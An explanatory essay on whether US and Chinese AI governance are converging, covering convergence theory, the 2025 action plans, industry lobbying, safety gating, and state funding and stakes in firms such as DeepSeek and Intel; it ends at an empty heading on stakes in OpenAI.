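# Are US and Chinese AI governance converging, and what would a shared state-market model mean for safety talks?

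## What are the two systems, and what would count as convergence?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). AI governance is the set of laws, spending programmes, ownership arrangements and official procedures through which a government influences how companies build and sell AI. It includes subsidies for chip factories and bans on selling chips abroad, as well as safety rules. Commentators have usually described the two countries as opposites. In this account, US companies lead and the government mostly does not intervene, while in China the state leads and companies follow. Some analysts now argue that both countries are moving towards a state-market model, in which government shapes the inputs to AI and the limits on it while competing companies build and sell AI models. Judging that claim requires a fair account of where each country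 started and a stricter definition of "converging" than the everyday one.

### The conventional contrast

The best-known version of the contrast comes from *Digital Empires* (2023) by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. Bradford sorts the leading digital powers into three models: market-driven in the United States, state-driven in China and rights-driven in the European Union. *Digital Empires* covers the digital economy as a whole, including privacy, antitrust, online speech and AI, though people now apply the labels to AI alone.

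The American model, in Bradford's account, favors small government on the grounds that intervention makes markets work worse, slows innovation, and threatens individual liberty, above all free speech. National security is the exception, where the state does have a role. The Chinese model pursues both technological dominance and political control. For years Chinese regulators went easy on the big internet platforms, which in return carried out surveillance and control for the state. Later the government decided that the largest companies had grown too powerful and used antitrust law against Alibaba and Tencent.

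In Bradford's account, each model keeps elements of the others, and the labels describe what a government tends to fall back on when it faces a hard trade-off. In 2023, Washington was already restricting exports of strategic technology, weighing a ban on TikTok and putting unprecedented sums into chips and AI. Bradford wrote in *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire* that it was therefore "modeling elements of China's state-driven model".

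Later commentary has often repeated the labels without the caveats. Jan Krikke, in an Asia Times column, contrasts American market forces with a Chinese "logic of coordination", and describes a US government that funds research and sets guardrails but directs nothing centrally. Jernite, Chen and colleagues are more careful in *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey of policy up to May 2026. They find that a few dominant companies set the path in the United States, while the federal government relies on voluntary commitments beforehand and lawsuits afterwards. China, they write, treats AI as the next stage of a decades-old digital industrial policy, in which the state directs investment in infrastructure and research, adapts the rules in advance and moves capital through state-owned enterprises. But they also describe the American companies and their government as interdependent, and they point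 out that concentration gives Washington unusual leverage. When a handful of providers control access to the best models, one contract dispute or national-security designation can disrupt the whole industry.

The contrast between the two systems still describes a real difference, although it now fits the United States less well than China. *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI*, from ICAS, a Washington think tank that studies US-China relations, observes that government equity stakes in AI companies are no longer a fringe idea in Washington, but adds that the United States "is not becoming China". Huq (2025), in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, questions whether national ideas about markets and rights explain how states behave. If they explain little, a change in American policy might be a response to conflict with China rather than a sign that Americans have changed their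 minds about markets.

### Who makes AI policy

The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the national policy documents that ministries and provinces carry out, such as the 2025 "AI+" opinions on spreading AI through industry, health care and city government. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, coordinates economic plans and large projects. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees manufacturing, telecommunications and technical standards. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and its content. It also runs the filing procedure, in which officials assess and record public-facing AI services before launch.

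The Five-Year Plan coordinates these bodies. China's legislature approved the fifteenth plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. According to Jernite and colleagues, the plan binds government bodies across the country, a new planning law requires ministries and local governments to make arrangements that match it, and central funds go first to its major projects. The state also owns interests in companies. Special commissions, known as SASACs, hold these interests and influence the companies' strategy as a shareholder would, without issuing regulations.

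In the United States, the White House sets direction through executive orders and plans, including the July 2025 AI action plan. The Commerce Department administers export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or services abroad. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. Congress passes federal laws and approves spending. States pass their own AI laws, and courts can strike down actions by any of these bodies.

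The two structures look more alike in practice than in law. Jernite and colleagues stress that legal authority in China is fully centralised, since a local rule that contradicts national law is void, and that fragmentation is therefore less of an issue there than in the United States. Wu (2025), in *Techno-Federalism*, looks at practice and finds that American states lead on AI regulation while the federal government plays a secondary role, that Chinese local governments have a pivotal part in implementing and experimenting with policy, and that both countries show "partial convergence towards a fragmentary approach". These findings are compatible, because a Chinese city may have no power to defy Beijing and still have plenty of room in deciding how to carry out its instructions. The local resemblance Wu describes is not evidence about who holds final authority.

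### What "convergence" means

During the Cold War, scholars debated whether capitalist and communist industrial societies would come to resemble each other. The economist Jan Tinbergen thought both would move towards an optimal mix of the two systems, while Zbigniew Brzezinski and Samuel Huntington, comparing the United States with the Soviet Union in 1964, expected each to develop in its own way. Bennett's 1991 review, *What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?*, took up this literature but focused on public policy, a much narrower subject than whole societies.

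The definition of policy convergence in common use comes from *Introduction* (Knill, 2005), the opening article of a journal issue on the subject. It defines convergence as any increase, over a given period, in the similarity of one or more characteristics of a policy across a given set of jurisdictions. Anyone claiming convergence therefore has to specify the characteristic, the jurisdictions and the period. If both governments subsidise chip factories in 2026, they have converged in that respect only if they were less alike before.

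The characteristic matters most, because countries can converge on one and drift apart on another.

- **Goals** are what a government wants from a policy. Washington and Beijing both want AI to drive economic growth and to extend their reach abroad, and have wanted it for years, so this is likeness without much recent movement.
- **Instruments** are the means: subsidies, equity stakes, export controls, tests before release. Knill counts separately the settings of an instrument, such as the size of a subsidy.
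- **Institutions** are the organisations and legal structures that wield the instruments. A Chinese regulator and an American one might run similar tests while only the American one has to defend its decisions before an independent court.
- **Outcomes** are the effects: how many companies survive, what the models do, who may use them.

Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, measure only what governments adopt, not outcomes, because the adoption of a programme "is a poor predictor of its implementation". Pollitt (2001), in *Clarifying Convergence*, a study of public-management reform, describes four stages in which governments converge first in what they say, then in what they decide, then in how they work, and finally in their results. A country can stop at any stage. Italy adopted a citizen's charter in 1993, a year or two after Britain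 and France, and relaunched it in 1995 because it had so little effect. In 1998 most Italians could not remember having heard of it. An announcement from the White House or the State Council deserves the same caution until money or enforcement follows.

Much of the disagreement about whether the United States and China are converging comes from people comparing different characteristics. QOSHE's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay on a site that reposts commentary, states that the two "are not converging on the same path to AI leadership". This claim is about strategy, and it could be true even as the two governments adopt more of the same instruments.

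The direction of change also matters. Suppose, using invented scores, that the United States began at 2 and China at 8 on a scale of state involvement in AI from 0 (none) to 10 (total).

- If the United States rises to 4 and China stays at 8, the gap shrinks from 6 to 4. The countries have converged, at a higher average level of state involvement.
- If the United States rises to 4 and China falls to 6, they have converged from both sides and the average has stayed at 5.
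- If the United States rises to 4 and China to 10, the gap is still 6. Holzinger and Knill call this "common movement in the same direction" and do not count it as convergence.
- If the United States rises to 3 and China to 10, both have moved the same way and they have grown further apart.

The first, second and third cases look identical if you examine only the United States. A list of new American interventions, however long, provides only the American number, and showing convergence also requires the Chinese one.

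The usual statistical measure of convergence is the fall in the standard deviation of policies across countries, which for two countries amounts to the gap used above. Knill distinguishes this from catching up, where a laggard changes faster than a leader, and from approach to an exemplary model, where one measures each country's distance from a third point. The claim that America is becoming like China is about catching up, while the claim that both are nearing a state-market model is about a third point and requires evidence of how far China was from that point to begin with. Plümper and Schneider (2009) tested the standard-deviation approach on artificial data and warn that it is likely to produce wrong inferences. With only two countries, one reversed decision in either capital can also flip the result.

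### What could cause it

Knill lists five causes of convergence: one power imposes a policy on another, countries harmonise under a treaty, they adjust to economic competition, they learn from or copy each other, or they respond separately to the same problem. Imposition requires a marked imbalance of power and harmonisation requires binding rules that both sides have accepted, so neither fits the American-Chinese case well. That leaves three explanations, or four if one adds lobbying.

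**Imitation** can follow from studying what worked elsewhere, or it can be plain copying. Bennett noted that urgency makes copying more likely, and officials working on AI feel they are in a race. But governments tend to look for models among countries with which they share cultural ties, and policies transfer best between similar institutions. Neither condition favors imitation between the US and China.

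**Competition** in this literature has a narrow meaning: governments loosen their rules to keep companies that could move elsewhere in an integrated market. The common prediction is that rules on how firms produce things will slide towards those of the laxest country. Rivalry between Washington and Beijing works partly in another way, since each government may match the other's subsidies or controls for the sake of power, even if no company could relocate. Trade barriers therefore weaken competition in the narrow sense without weakening the rivalry.

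**A shared shock** can lead governments to adopt similar policies without any contact between them. Holzinger and Knill compare it to people opening their umbrellas at the same time in a rainstorm. If AI needs vast amounts of electricity everywhere, two governments may independently start planning power stations. Bennett warned against assuming that similar policies must have an international cause.

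Wu's explanation is **common lobbying**. Wu argues that the technology industry in both countries has become a co-regulator and plays local and central authorities off against each other to get the rules it prefers. Holzinger and Knill would classify business pressure as a form of competition, reasoning that companies cannot force governments to do anything, but Wu gives the industry a larger role.

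These causes usually act together. *State of the art*, by Holzinger, Jörgens and Knill, reports a comparison of twenty-two environmental policies across forty-three countries from 1945 to 2000. Policies converged considerably from the early 1970s, with peaks around the UN environmental conferences of 1972 and 1992. Imitation, binding law and political or financial conditions drove most of the convergence, but independent responses to pressing problems were also important.

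The cause of convergence affects how long it will last and how much it matters. Countries can choose the same policy instruments and spending patterns for different reasons. Houlihan's *Sport policy convergence* shows this in elite sport, where governments have paid for medals to win diplomatic recognition, build national identity or prove an ideology superior. Two governments that buy stakes in chip companies to defeat each other have converged on an instrument, but their aims remain opposed. Knill also reports the view, which other scholars contest, that ideas are harder to change than instruments and their settings. If that view is right, we would expect the United States and China to converge first in their instruments and much later, if ever, in their beliefs about markets and the state.

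### Four tests

Bradford's 2023 typology is a convenient baseline, so the table applies the definition to four policy areas from 2023 to December 2026. The funding row reflects Houlihan's warning that what looks like convergence can turn out to be divergence on closer inspection. In Houlihan's hypothetical example, countries halve the gap in their spending on youth sport, but the money starts to come from different ministries.

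| Area | Counts for convergence | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Funding and ownership | The gap narrows in how much each government spends on AI, and both hold company shares that carry similar powers | Both spend more and the gap stays, or the totals draw closer while sources and powers differ |
| Competition | The two markets grow closer in their number of serious rivals, and both governments treat the leading firms in similar ways | One market concentrates while the other spreads out, or one state picks winners and the other does not |
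| Release rules | Both governments come to check models before release, for similar risks and with similar power to refuse | The checks address different risks, or one government can compel and the other can only ask |
| Protection | Both restrict foreign chips, models and investment by similar means and to a more similar extent | Both add barriers at the same pace, or one mainly withholds exports while the other mainly keeps out imports |

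## Why do some analysts say the two countries are converging?

In July 2023 the economist David Skilling argued in *Competitive isomorphism & US/China policy convergence* that the two countries were growing more alike because the United States was moving toward China. For decades people in the United States and elsewhere had hoped that China would come to resemble the West as it joined the world economy, but by the early 2020s few still expected it. Other authors have since made arguments like Skilling's about AI. They agree that the contrast between an American market and a Chinese state is out of date, but disagree about which policies have become more alike, why, and whether China has moved as well.

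### Rivals who grow alike

Skilling calls the process "competitive isomorphism" (isomorphism means sameness of form). Countries in strategic competition are pushed to adopt some of the same policies as they try to strengthen their position, even if they started out fundamentally different. Skilling's examples come from economic policy in general: restrictions on trade and investment, aggressive industrial policy, efforts to depend less on China, and more concern with national security. The shift began under Donald Trump's first administration and grew under Joe Biden's. Skilling concludes that it is structural and will probably continue whoever is president, even though the two countries' interests, values and worldviews remain very different.

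Simmons (2025) applies a similar argument to AI in *China and the U.S. AI Race*, an honors thesis at Duke University. Simmons concludes that Washington increasingly mirrors Beijing's protectionist state intervention, and rejects the opposition between a state-centred China and a laissez-faire America. To find the dominant ideals for AI in each country and how they shape the technology, Simmons used statistics and close reading to analyse government regulations, court cases, corporate reports, scientific papers and intellectual debate.

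One theme of the thesis, subtitled *Convergence by Competition*, is mimetic rivalry, an idea from the French theorist René Girard. He held that people learn what to want by watching others, so two rivals end up wanting the same thing and behave more and more alike as they fight over it. Skilling's competitors copy a policy because they expect it to make them stronger. In Girard's theory, the rival's desire is itself the reason to want something, so imitation could spread even to policies that help neither side. Simmons hopes to use the comparison to find areas where the two countries' values might align, and so encourage dialogue about harmful uses of AI.

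Simmons's mix of sources is better for finding out what people in each country want from AI than for measuring how far policy has moved. There is little direct evidence that Washington is copying Beijing. *Yes, We Do Want to Be Like China* (2025), an essay from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, openly recommends doing so. But the essay also complains that the accepted view in Washington allows some government involvement in the economy only if nobody emulates China.

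Others infer the copying from the results. Dani Rodrik, a Harvard economist, argued in Diplomatic Courier in 2024 that America was now emulating China's long-standing strategy of sheltering its own industries while selling into foreign markets. A Chinese policymaker once described this strategy to Rodrik as "opening the window, but placing a screen on it". Caixin Global's *America and China's Two-Track AI Race* (2025) similarly describes the Genesis Mission as a pivot towards the kind of national mobilization that Americans had long criticized. In this late-2025 programme, the US Department of Energy combines federal scientific data and supercomputers with private AI.

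But the United States has its own history of state involvement in technology. Wu recounts how the Defense Department financed and directed American computing during the Cold War and built ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The department's funding for computer science fell to a two-decade low in 1975, and by 1980 federal agencies were handing regulatory work to private industry. Compared with 1960, some of the recent movement looks like a return to an older American practice. That practice was also driven by rivalry and caused similar worries. The Spectator Australia's *China envy* (2021) recalls that commentators on both left and right feared throughout the Cold War that the United States was coming to resemble the Soviet Union.

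Rivalry with China also explains less of American policy than the government's slogans suggest. The White House put "Winning the Race" on the cover of its July 2025 AI plan. Yet Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the same administration angered national-security experts by letting Nvidia resume sales of certain AI chips to China. A government that cared only about beating China probably would not have allowed those sales.

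### Two action plans, three shared aims

Both countries published AI action plans in July 2025. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* compares them and finds that both aim to spread AI through the domestic economy, promote exports and open models, and manage risks without slowing development. The plans differ sharply in tone, since the White House wrote about American dominance while China opposed US hegemony and promised to help other countries build their own AI.

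Both governments now want particular industries to adopt AI, though their earlier priorities differed. Biden's officials believed that scaling up the most capable models was strategically critical, and they paid less attention to getting particular industries to use AI. Trump's plan promised federal programmes to help specific industries, along with testing environments where companies could try AI tools under lighter regulation. In China, officials during and just after the Covid lockdowns cared mostly about whether technology served the Communist Party's ideological interests, and venture capital investment fell sharply. They later loosened some controls to revive growth, and now expect local governments and businesses to use AI in factories, hospitals and farming.

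The second aim brought a larger change in Washington than in Beijing. Biden's administration had largely left companies to sell their own products abroad, while Trump's plan proposed "full-stack" export packages, which combine several AI technologies, with support from the US International Development Finance Corporation. Biden's officials had also studied the risks of open models at length before deciding that restrictions were premature. Trump's plan praised open models without discussing the risks and called the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer". China already had an advantage in cheap open-weight models, and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 convinced the country's leaders that such models could compete internationally. China also announced a World AI Cooperation Organization. Washington still differed from Beijing in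 planning to favor countries that would join its alliance and match its export controls.

The US came to put less emphasis on AI risk and China more, which left them in roughly the same position. Under Biden, the US gave safety about as much weight as economic opportunity. Trump's plan never uses the phrase "AI safety", although it keeps much of the substance under other names, such as "robustness" and "novel national security risks". Meanwhile, Chinese policy documents had slowly begun to cover the dangers of frontier models more. Both governments seemed to think they could deal with the risks once they had secured a competitive advantage. But Just Security adds that the two were still far apart in absolute terms. The US had named specific risks and assigned particular agencies to test for them, while the Chinese plan called vaguely for "timely risk assessment".

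The White House issued its plan to direct its own agencies. China released its plan through a conference in Shanghai, and Just Security interprets it as a sign of where policy is heading rather than an instruction. Comparing the plans therefore gives good evidence of each government's stated goals but weak evidence of what it does. Just Security itself expects the two countries to implement their plans very differently. Almost any government with an AI industry would also want more AI adoption and exports, so we can learn little about the United States and China in particular from these shared aims.

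AI Proem's *AI Strategy Convergence* argues that American and Chinese companies are converging. American labs had been pursuing artificial general intelligence while Chinese firms put "good-enough" AI into shopping, search and factories, but investors are now pressing the American labs for products too. Companies could converge in this way without either government changing its policies.

### Companies as co-regulators

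Wu argues in the *Harvard National Security Journal* (December 2025) that both countries have fragmented rules because they are moving from opposite starting points. The United States is moving away from free-market policy towards national security, but constitutional limits on federal power leave much of the work to states and companies. China still has central control but now leaves more to local governments and private firms. The technology industry fills the gaps in both countries' rules.

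American companies have several ways of shaping AI rules. Workday, which sells software for hiring and managing staff, circulated a model AI bill among Californian lawmakers, and the bill's wording appeared verbatim in bills in six states. When California considered a 2024 bill that would have required developers to test large models and be able to shut them down, AI start-ups threatened to leave the state. The governor vetoed the bill, partly to stop businesses from moving to more permissive states. Banks asked the US Treasury to override state AI laws that affected them.

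Chinese firms gain influence by making themselves useful to local officials and judges. In 2024 a court in Shenzhen began using an AI system, built on a private company's model, that recommends orders to the presiding judge. Courts that buy such systems depend on the supplier for updates and security. Wu also cites figures from the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang on e-commerce disputes between 2019 and 2021. Most of these disputes went to a special internet court in Hangzhou, the home city of the online retailer Alibaba. The court upheld the platforms' own rules and enforcement decisions in more than 98% of cases.

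Local governments also have some freedom. The central government grades local officials on whether they hit its targets and pays little attention to how. Shenzhen's AI plan favors consumer products such as phones and home appliances, while the city of Beijing puts public services and social stability first. Local experiments can also change national policy. National rules capped foreign ownership of data centres at 50%. In April 2024, after years of experiments in special economic zones, the industry ministry relaxed the cap in four places.

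The case for convergence is stronger on the American side, where Workday's wording can be traced from one bill to the next. The Hangzhou figures are about online shopping in the years before ChatGPT, and a court that enforces a marketplace's terms is not letting an AI company write the law. Wu also reports that more than 92% of large Chinese companies had Communist Party cells by 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the state is retreating. The Party leadership can also still suspend or amend any local experiment. The evidence supports only partial convergence. Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Beyond the AI Cold War* (2026) also finds that local governments in the two countries are adopting similar solutions, while the national governments are heading in opposite directions.

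### The argument in numbered form

None of these authors makes the whole case, but their claims fit together into a single argument:

1. A few years ago the US government left most decisions about AI to companies, while the Chinese government directed investment and vetted what companies released.
2. Since then Washington has adopted measures that Beijing already used, including industrial policy, barriers to trade and investment, and government help for exporters.
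3. Over the same period Beijing has given companies and local governments more room, or has at least increased its own control by less than Washington has.
4. The gap has therefore narrowed, and both countries are approaching a state-market model.
5. The forces that brought them closer, whether rivalry or the influence of the technology industry, will last.
6. The two countries will therefore stay close or grow closer still.

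Premise 2 has the most support, and every author above accepts some form of it. Premise 1 is true only with qualifications. Washington was already restricting chip exports in 2023, so the original gap between the two countries was smaller than the premise suggests, and they can have converged only by that smaller amount.

The argument is most likely to fail at premise 3. Just Security and Wu both think China has relaxed state control. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, says China has had the world's most burdensome AI regulations for four years and keeps adding to them. The early rules protected censorship. Over the past two years the government has added rules on labeling AI-generated content, psychological harm and job losses. Both descriptions may be right, because a government can relax its ideological campaigns and its hold on investment while writing more rules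 for products. In that case China has moved towards the United States in industrial policy and away from it in regulation.

It is also possible that China hardly moved because it was already close to the state-market model. A column on interest.co.nz, a New Zealand financial news site, compares the Chinese state to a platform company like Apple. The state sets the direction, the standards and the rules for entry, and firms compete fiercely within that structure. If China has worked this way for years, only the United States has moved, and "meeting in the middle" is the wrong description.

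Even if all the premises are true, the step from 5 to 6 is weak, because a lasting rivalry could also move both countries in the same direction without narrowing the gap between them.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations are easiest to tell apart by their predictions. The table entries for Skilling, Just Security and Wu are their own forecasts, and the other two entries follow from the reasoning in those sources.

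| Account | Cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Skilling | Strategic economic competition | US intervention continues under either party |
| Simmons | Rivals imitate each other | Washington goes on mirroring Beijing for as long as the rivalry lasts |
| Just Security | Each government rethought its own policy, for its own reasons | Goals stay similar while implementation differs |
| Wu | The technology industry acts as a co-regulator | Industry gains influence and rules stay fragmented, while further convergence is uncertain |
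| American University's *Two superpowers, one playbook* (2025) | Officials in both countries face similar incentives | Day-to-day administration is alike, whatever the leaders say |

The American University essay argues that civil servants facing complex problems behave in similar ways under any political system. China has about 8 million civil servants and the US federal government about 3 million. But if officials have always behaved alike, this explains why the two countries are similar, not why they would be becoming more similar.

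If relations between Washington and Beijing improved, the pressure to imitate would ease on Skilling's account but not by much on Wu's, because companies would still want favorable rules. In practice, the rivalry and companies' interests are hard to separate as causes, because companies make use of the rivalry. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America calls it an open secret in the capital: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Some people who invoke China believe what they say, while others want contracts or looser regulation. A policy that looks like a response to Beijing may therefore have started as a request from a company.

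### What 2026 has overtaken

The claim that safety has a muted place in American policy has held up worst. In 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, released Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that Mythos alarmed US officials into opening a dialogue with China on guardrails. The White House then considered giving security agencies access to frontier models before the public. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that after sixteen months of a hands-off approach the administration was building something "arguably more intrusive" than the policy it had scrapped. By July, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy 2026) was describing a de facto licensing regime for American models, which would mean that release was no longer left up to the developer. Just Security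 had allowed for such a change, however, noting that both governments were keeping testing bodies that could support tougher measures if the risks materialized.

In 2025 both governments played down safety, but by mid-2026 both could hold up a model's release. Compliance Week, a trade publication, says they now have "the same control point". China gained this power through a filing system that dates from 2023, and the United States through emergency measures. Their reasons also differed, since Chinese regulators were first concerned with censorship, while the Americans worried about cyberattacks. Neither imitation nor a shared shock explains the similarity very well. The Carnegie Endowment also considers China's requirements far heavier than anything in either version of Trump's 2026 order on AI.

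Wu's forecast of continued federal inaction has also proved wrong. Data & Society (2026), a research institute critical of the administration, describes "big government, executive action, and federal intervention". The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations reports that Congress and the administration are weighing export controls and licensing for the most advanced models. When a government directive led Anthropic to suspend its models, customers who relied on them lost service overnight. A company whose models can be suspended by one directive is a weaker co-regulator than Wu's account requires. As Washington takes more power over AI, it comes closer to Beijing under Simmons's version of the convergence argument, which is about intervention, but it may be moving away from the fragmented authority that Wu says the two countries share.

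The shared enthusiasm for exports also looks less secure. The US government forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its latest models, and although it later restored access, critics quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC* warned that this could undercut the American export programme. Foreign buyers now have to consider that Washington might cut off their access. China kept promoting open models, which nobody can withdraw from users who have already downloaded them. In mid-2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model.

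Skilling's prediction has proved the most accurate, since American intervention has continued and grown under a president from the other party. Washington has even begun to debate whether the government should own shares in leading AI companies. Zhang (2026), in *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?*, doubts that this is evidence of convergence, though it sounds like the strongest yet. Zhang argues that China's investment in DeepSeek is part of an effort to coordinate the company's products with the rest of the AI supply chain, and that seeing it as simple support for a national champion would be naive. Zhang warns that the United States could end up with an old-fashioned state capitalism just as China moves on to something more sophisticated.

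## How much AI do the two governments fund and own?

Shares in AI labs are so far a small part of what either government spends on AI, though they get most of the attention. China supports AI through local subsidies, spending by state-owned enterprises, and investment funds that buy shares in companies. The United States has relied on government purchases and on grants and tax credits for chip factories. It took its first large stake in a chip company only in August 2025.

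### How Chinese state funds work

A guidance fund begins when a ministry, province or city puts up part of the capital and names the industries it wants to build. It hires a manager, who finds other investors and picks the companies. If a city puts in 1 billion yuan and the manager raises another 4 billion, the city has directed 5 billion yuan to an industry such as robotics while supplying only a fifth of it. Many guidance funds invest in smaller funds instead of companies, and those funds raise more outside money. To attract investors, the government may agree to take losses first or give up part of its profit. In return it often requires the fund to invest a minimum amount in local firms.

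The advertised sizes of these funds are a poor guide to what they spend. Researchers at Georgetown University counted 1,741 guidance funds in early 2020, with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan, but the funds had raised only 4.76 trillion. Much of the outside money came from state banks and state-owned enterprises rather than private investors. Cities used the funds to lure companies from other cities, and in January 2025 the State Council told them to stop setting up funds for that purpose.

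According to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, 80% of the contest for Chinese government support takes place at the local level. The support is unpredictable, lasting one year for 34% of the industries that receive it and more than a decade for 24.5%. Investors cannot tell in advance how long it will last, so they undervalue the shares of subsidised companies, and those companies then pay more to raise capital. A subsidy can therefore reduce the private investment a firm attracts.

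The best-known national fund is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which invests in chips. Its third phase began in May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), slightly more than the first two phases combined. The finance ministry is the largest shareholder, with about 17%, and six state-owned banks together hold about a third. The fund runs for fifteen years, and the banks expected to pay in their contributions over up to ten years. Spread evenly over fifteen years, the capital comes to about 23 billion yuan a year, or roughly $3 billion. Press reports that compare the full $47.5 billion with one year of American spending are therefore comparing a multi-year total with an annual figure.

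The National AI Industry Investment Fund, an offshoot of the Big Fund, started in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). Zhang explains in The Wire China that this money came from the Big Fund's third phase. Adding the two funds together therefore counts it twice. Like the Big Fund, the AI fund aims to make China less dependent on foreign suppliers, but it can invest across the whole industry, from chip design to applications.

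Cities also subsidise computing directly. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year in vouchers to companies that rent computing power to train large models. A voucher covers up to half of the rental contract, or 60% for a start-up, up to a maximum of 10 million yuan. A start-up with a 2 million yuan contract can pay as little as 800,000 yuan. In July 2025 Shanghai announced vouchers worth 1 billion yuan, of which 600 million was for computing and the rest for using models and buying training data. These sums are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and they matter most to smaller firms.

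State-owned enterprises spend on a larger scale. Jernite and colleagues describe public computing centres, which telecoms operators run on sites that the state coordinates nationally, alongside the private clouds of Alibaba, Huawei and others. Little of the state-owned enterprises' spending would appear in a list of AI subsidies, because it takes the form of company investment.

### The state and DeepSeek

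DeepSeek opened its first round of outside funding in the spring of 2026. Until then, its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had funded it out of profits. Many expected the state's Big Fund to lead the round, which would have made the state the most important outside investor in China's best-known AI lab.

In the end, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, led the round with about 20 billion yuan of his own money out of roughly 50 billion, as Jiang (2026) reported in June in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The deal valued the company at about 400 billion yuan ($59.2 billion). The state invested through the National AI Industry Investment Fund, but put in only 1 billion yuan, a figure that Jennifer Read's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* attributes to unnamed people familiar with the deal.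 The internet company Tencent invested 10 billion yuan, and the battery maker CATL invested 5 billion.

The state fund invested one billion yuan, 2% of the money raised, for about 0.25% of a company worth 400 billion. It got better terms than the size of its investment suggests. Other outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, where they have no votes in DeepSeek and cannot sell for five years. The state fund invested in DeepSeek directly, kept its voting rights and may sell at any time, and no minor investor gets such terms for its money alone. Its stake is too small to outvote anyone, so Liang remains in control, but the fund is the only outside shareholder from that round with a vote.

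State-linked investment was much larger in the second round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions had joined it. According to company registration records described on 20 November in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, and an entity under Citic Securities, a broker in the state-owned Citic group, each supplied about 7.7% of the money. China Telecom, another state operator, contributed less. Tencent and CATL again contributed more, at about 9.6% each.

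The investors in this round hold their shares through a single partnership, which owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. China Mobile and the Citic entity each hold 7.7% of the partnership, or about 1.3% of DeepSeek. If the round raised 105.5 billion yuan, as reported earlier, each paid around 8 billion. Together they would have invested about sixteen times as much as the national AI fund did in June.

Jernite and colleagues overstate the national AI fund's role in DeepSeek when they write that it "anchors" funding rounds in Chinese model developers. Private companies and the founder supplied most of the capital in DeepSeek's first round. The largest state investments in the second came from enterprises with their own commercial reasons to invest, since telecoms operators sell the computing that AI models run on. The state has a stake in DeepSeek and access that other investors lack, but it has not supplied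 much of the company's capital.

### American chip subsidies and the Intel stake

The main American subsidy predates the current enthusiasm for government ownership. In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which set aside $39 billion in incentives for chip factories and about $11 billion for research. The act also created a tax credit worth 25% of a company's investment in a chip plant, and Congress raised the rate to 35% in 2025. A company that spends $10 billion on a qualifying plant now gets $3.5 billion back, and the law sets no limit on the total. Neither the act nor the 2025 increase gave the government any shares.

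Intel had won a large grant under the CHIPS Act but had received only $2.2 billion of it by August 2025, because the Commerce Department pays in stages as factories progress. On 22 August, the Trump administration agreed to pay the remaining $5.7 billion, plus $3.2 billion from a separate programme to make secure chips for the military. In exchange, the government received about 433 million new Intel shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake.

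The government had already awarded Intel the $8.9 billion and later received shares for it, so a total that includes both Intel's grant and the purchase of the stake counts most of that money twice. The United States owns about a tenth of Intel but accepted very little control. It has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also holds a five-year warrant to buy another 5% at $20 a share, but can use it only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factory business. The Chinese fund owns a very small share of DeepSeek but kept its voting rights.

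CSIS sees the Intel deal as a sign that Washington likes to pick winning firms, whereas China usually backs a whole sector and lets companies compete. The contrast holds for the vouchers and most guidance funds, but Beijing's funds also back individual firms, such as DeepSeek. Intel is not an AI lab and makes few of the chips used to train frontier models. The government mainly wanted an American company that could manufacture advanced chips at home. The administration has since taken a stake in IBM as well (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Washington has also demanded payments tied to chip export licences, which bring in revenue but do not fund AI.

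### Land, power and government contracts

The US government supports data centres mostly with faster approvals and land, and sometimes with cheap loans for their electricity supply. In July 2025 the White House ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to open federal land to them. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, where private developers would build and pay for the facilities. That November the department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose output Microsoft had agreed to buy.

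In China the state owns the grid and most of the big generating companies, so government planners decide whether to build more supply. China produced 31.7% of the world's electricity in 2023, more than double the American output, according to CSIS. Some provinces also subsidise AI outside any AI budget, by cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. The discount covers part of the cost of the extra electricity that these less efficient chips use.

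The US government is also a large customer. Jernite and colleagues report that major federal agencies committed roughly $7 billion to cloud computing contracts in the 2022 financial year, mostly with a handful of companies. Only part of that money paid for AI. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is a small sum for companies of this size. Federal agencies also fund AI research in universities and national laboratories, now including the Genesis Mission, and the military runs its own programmes.

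### The talks about stakes in OpenAI and other labs

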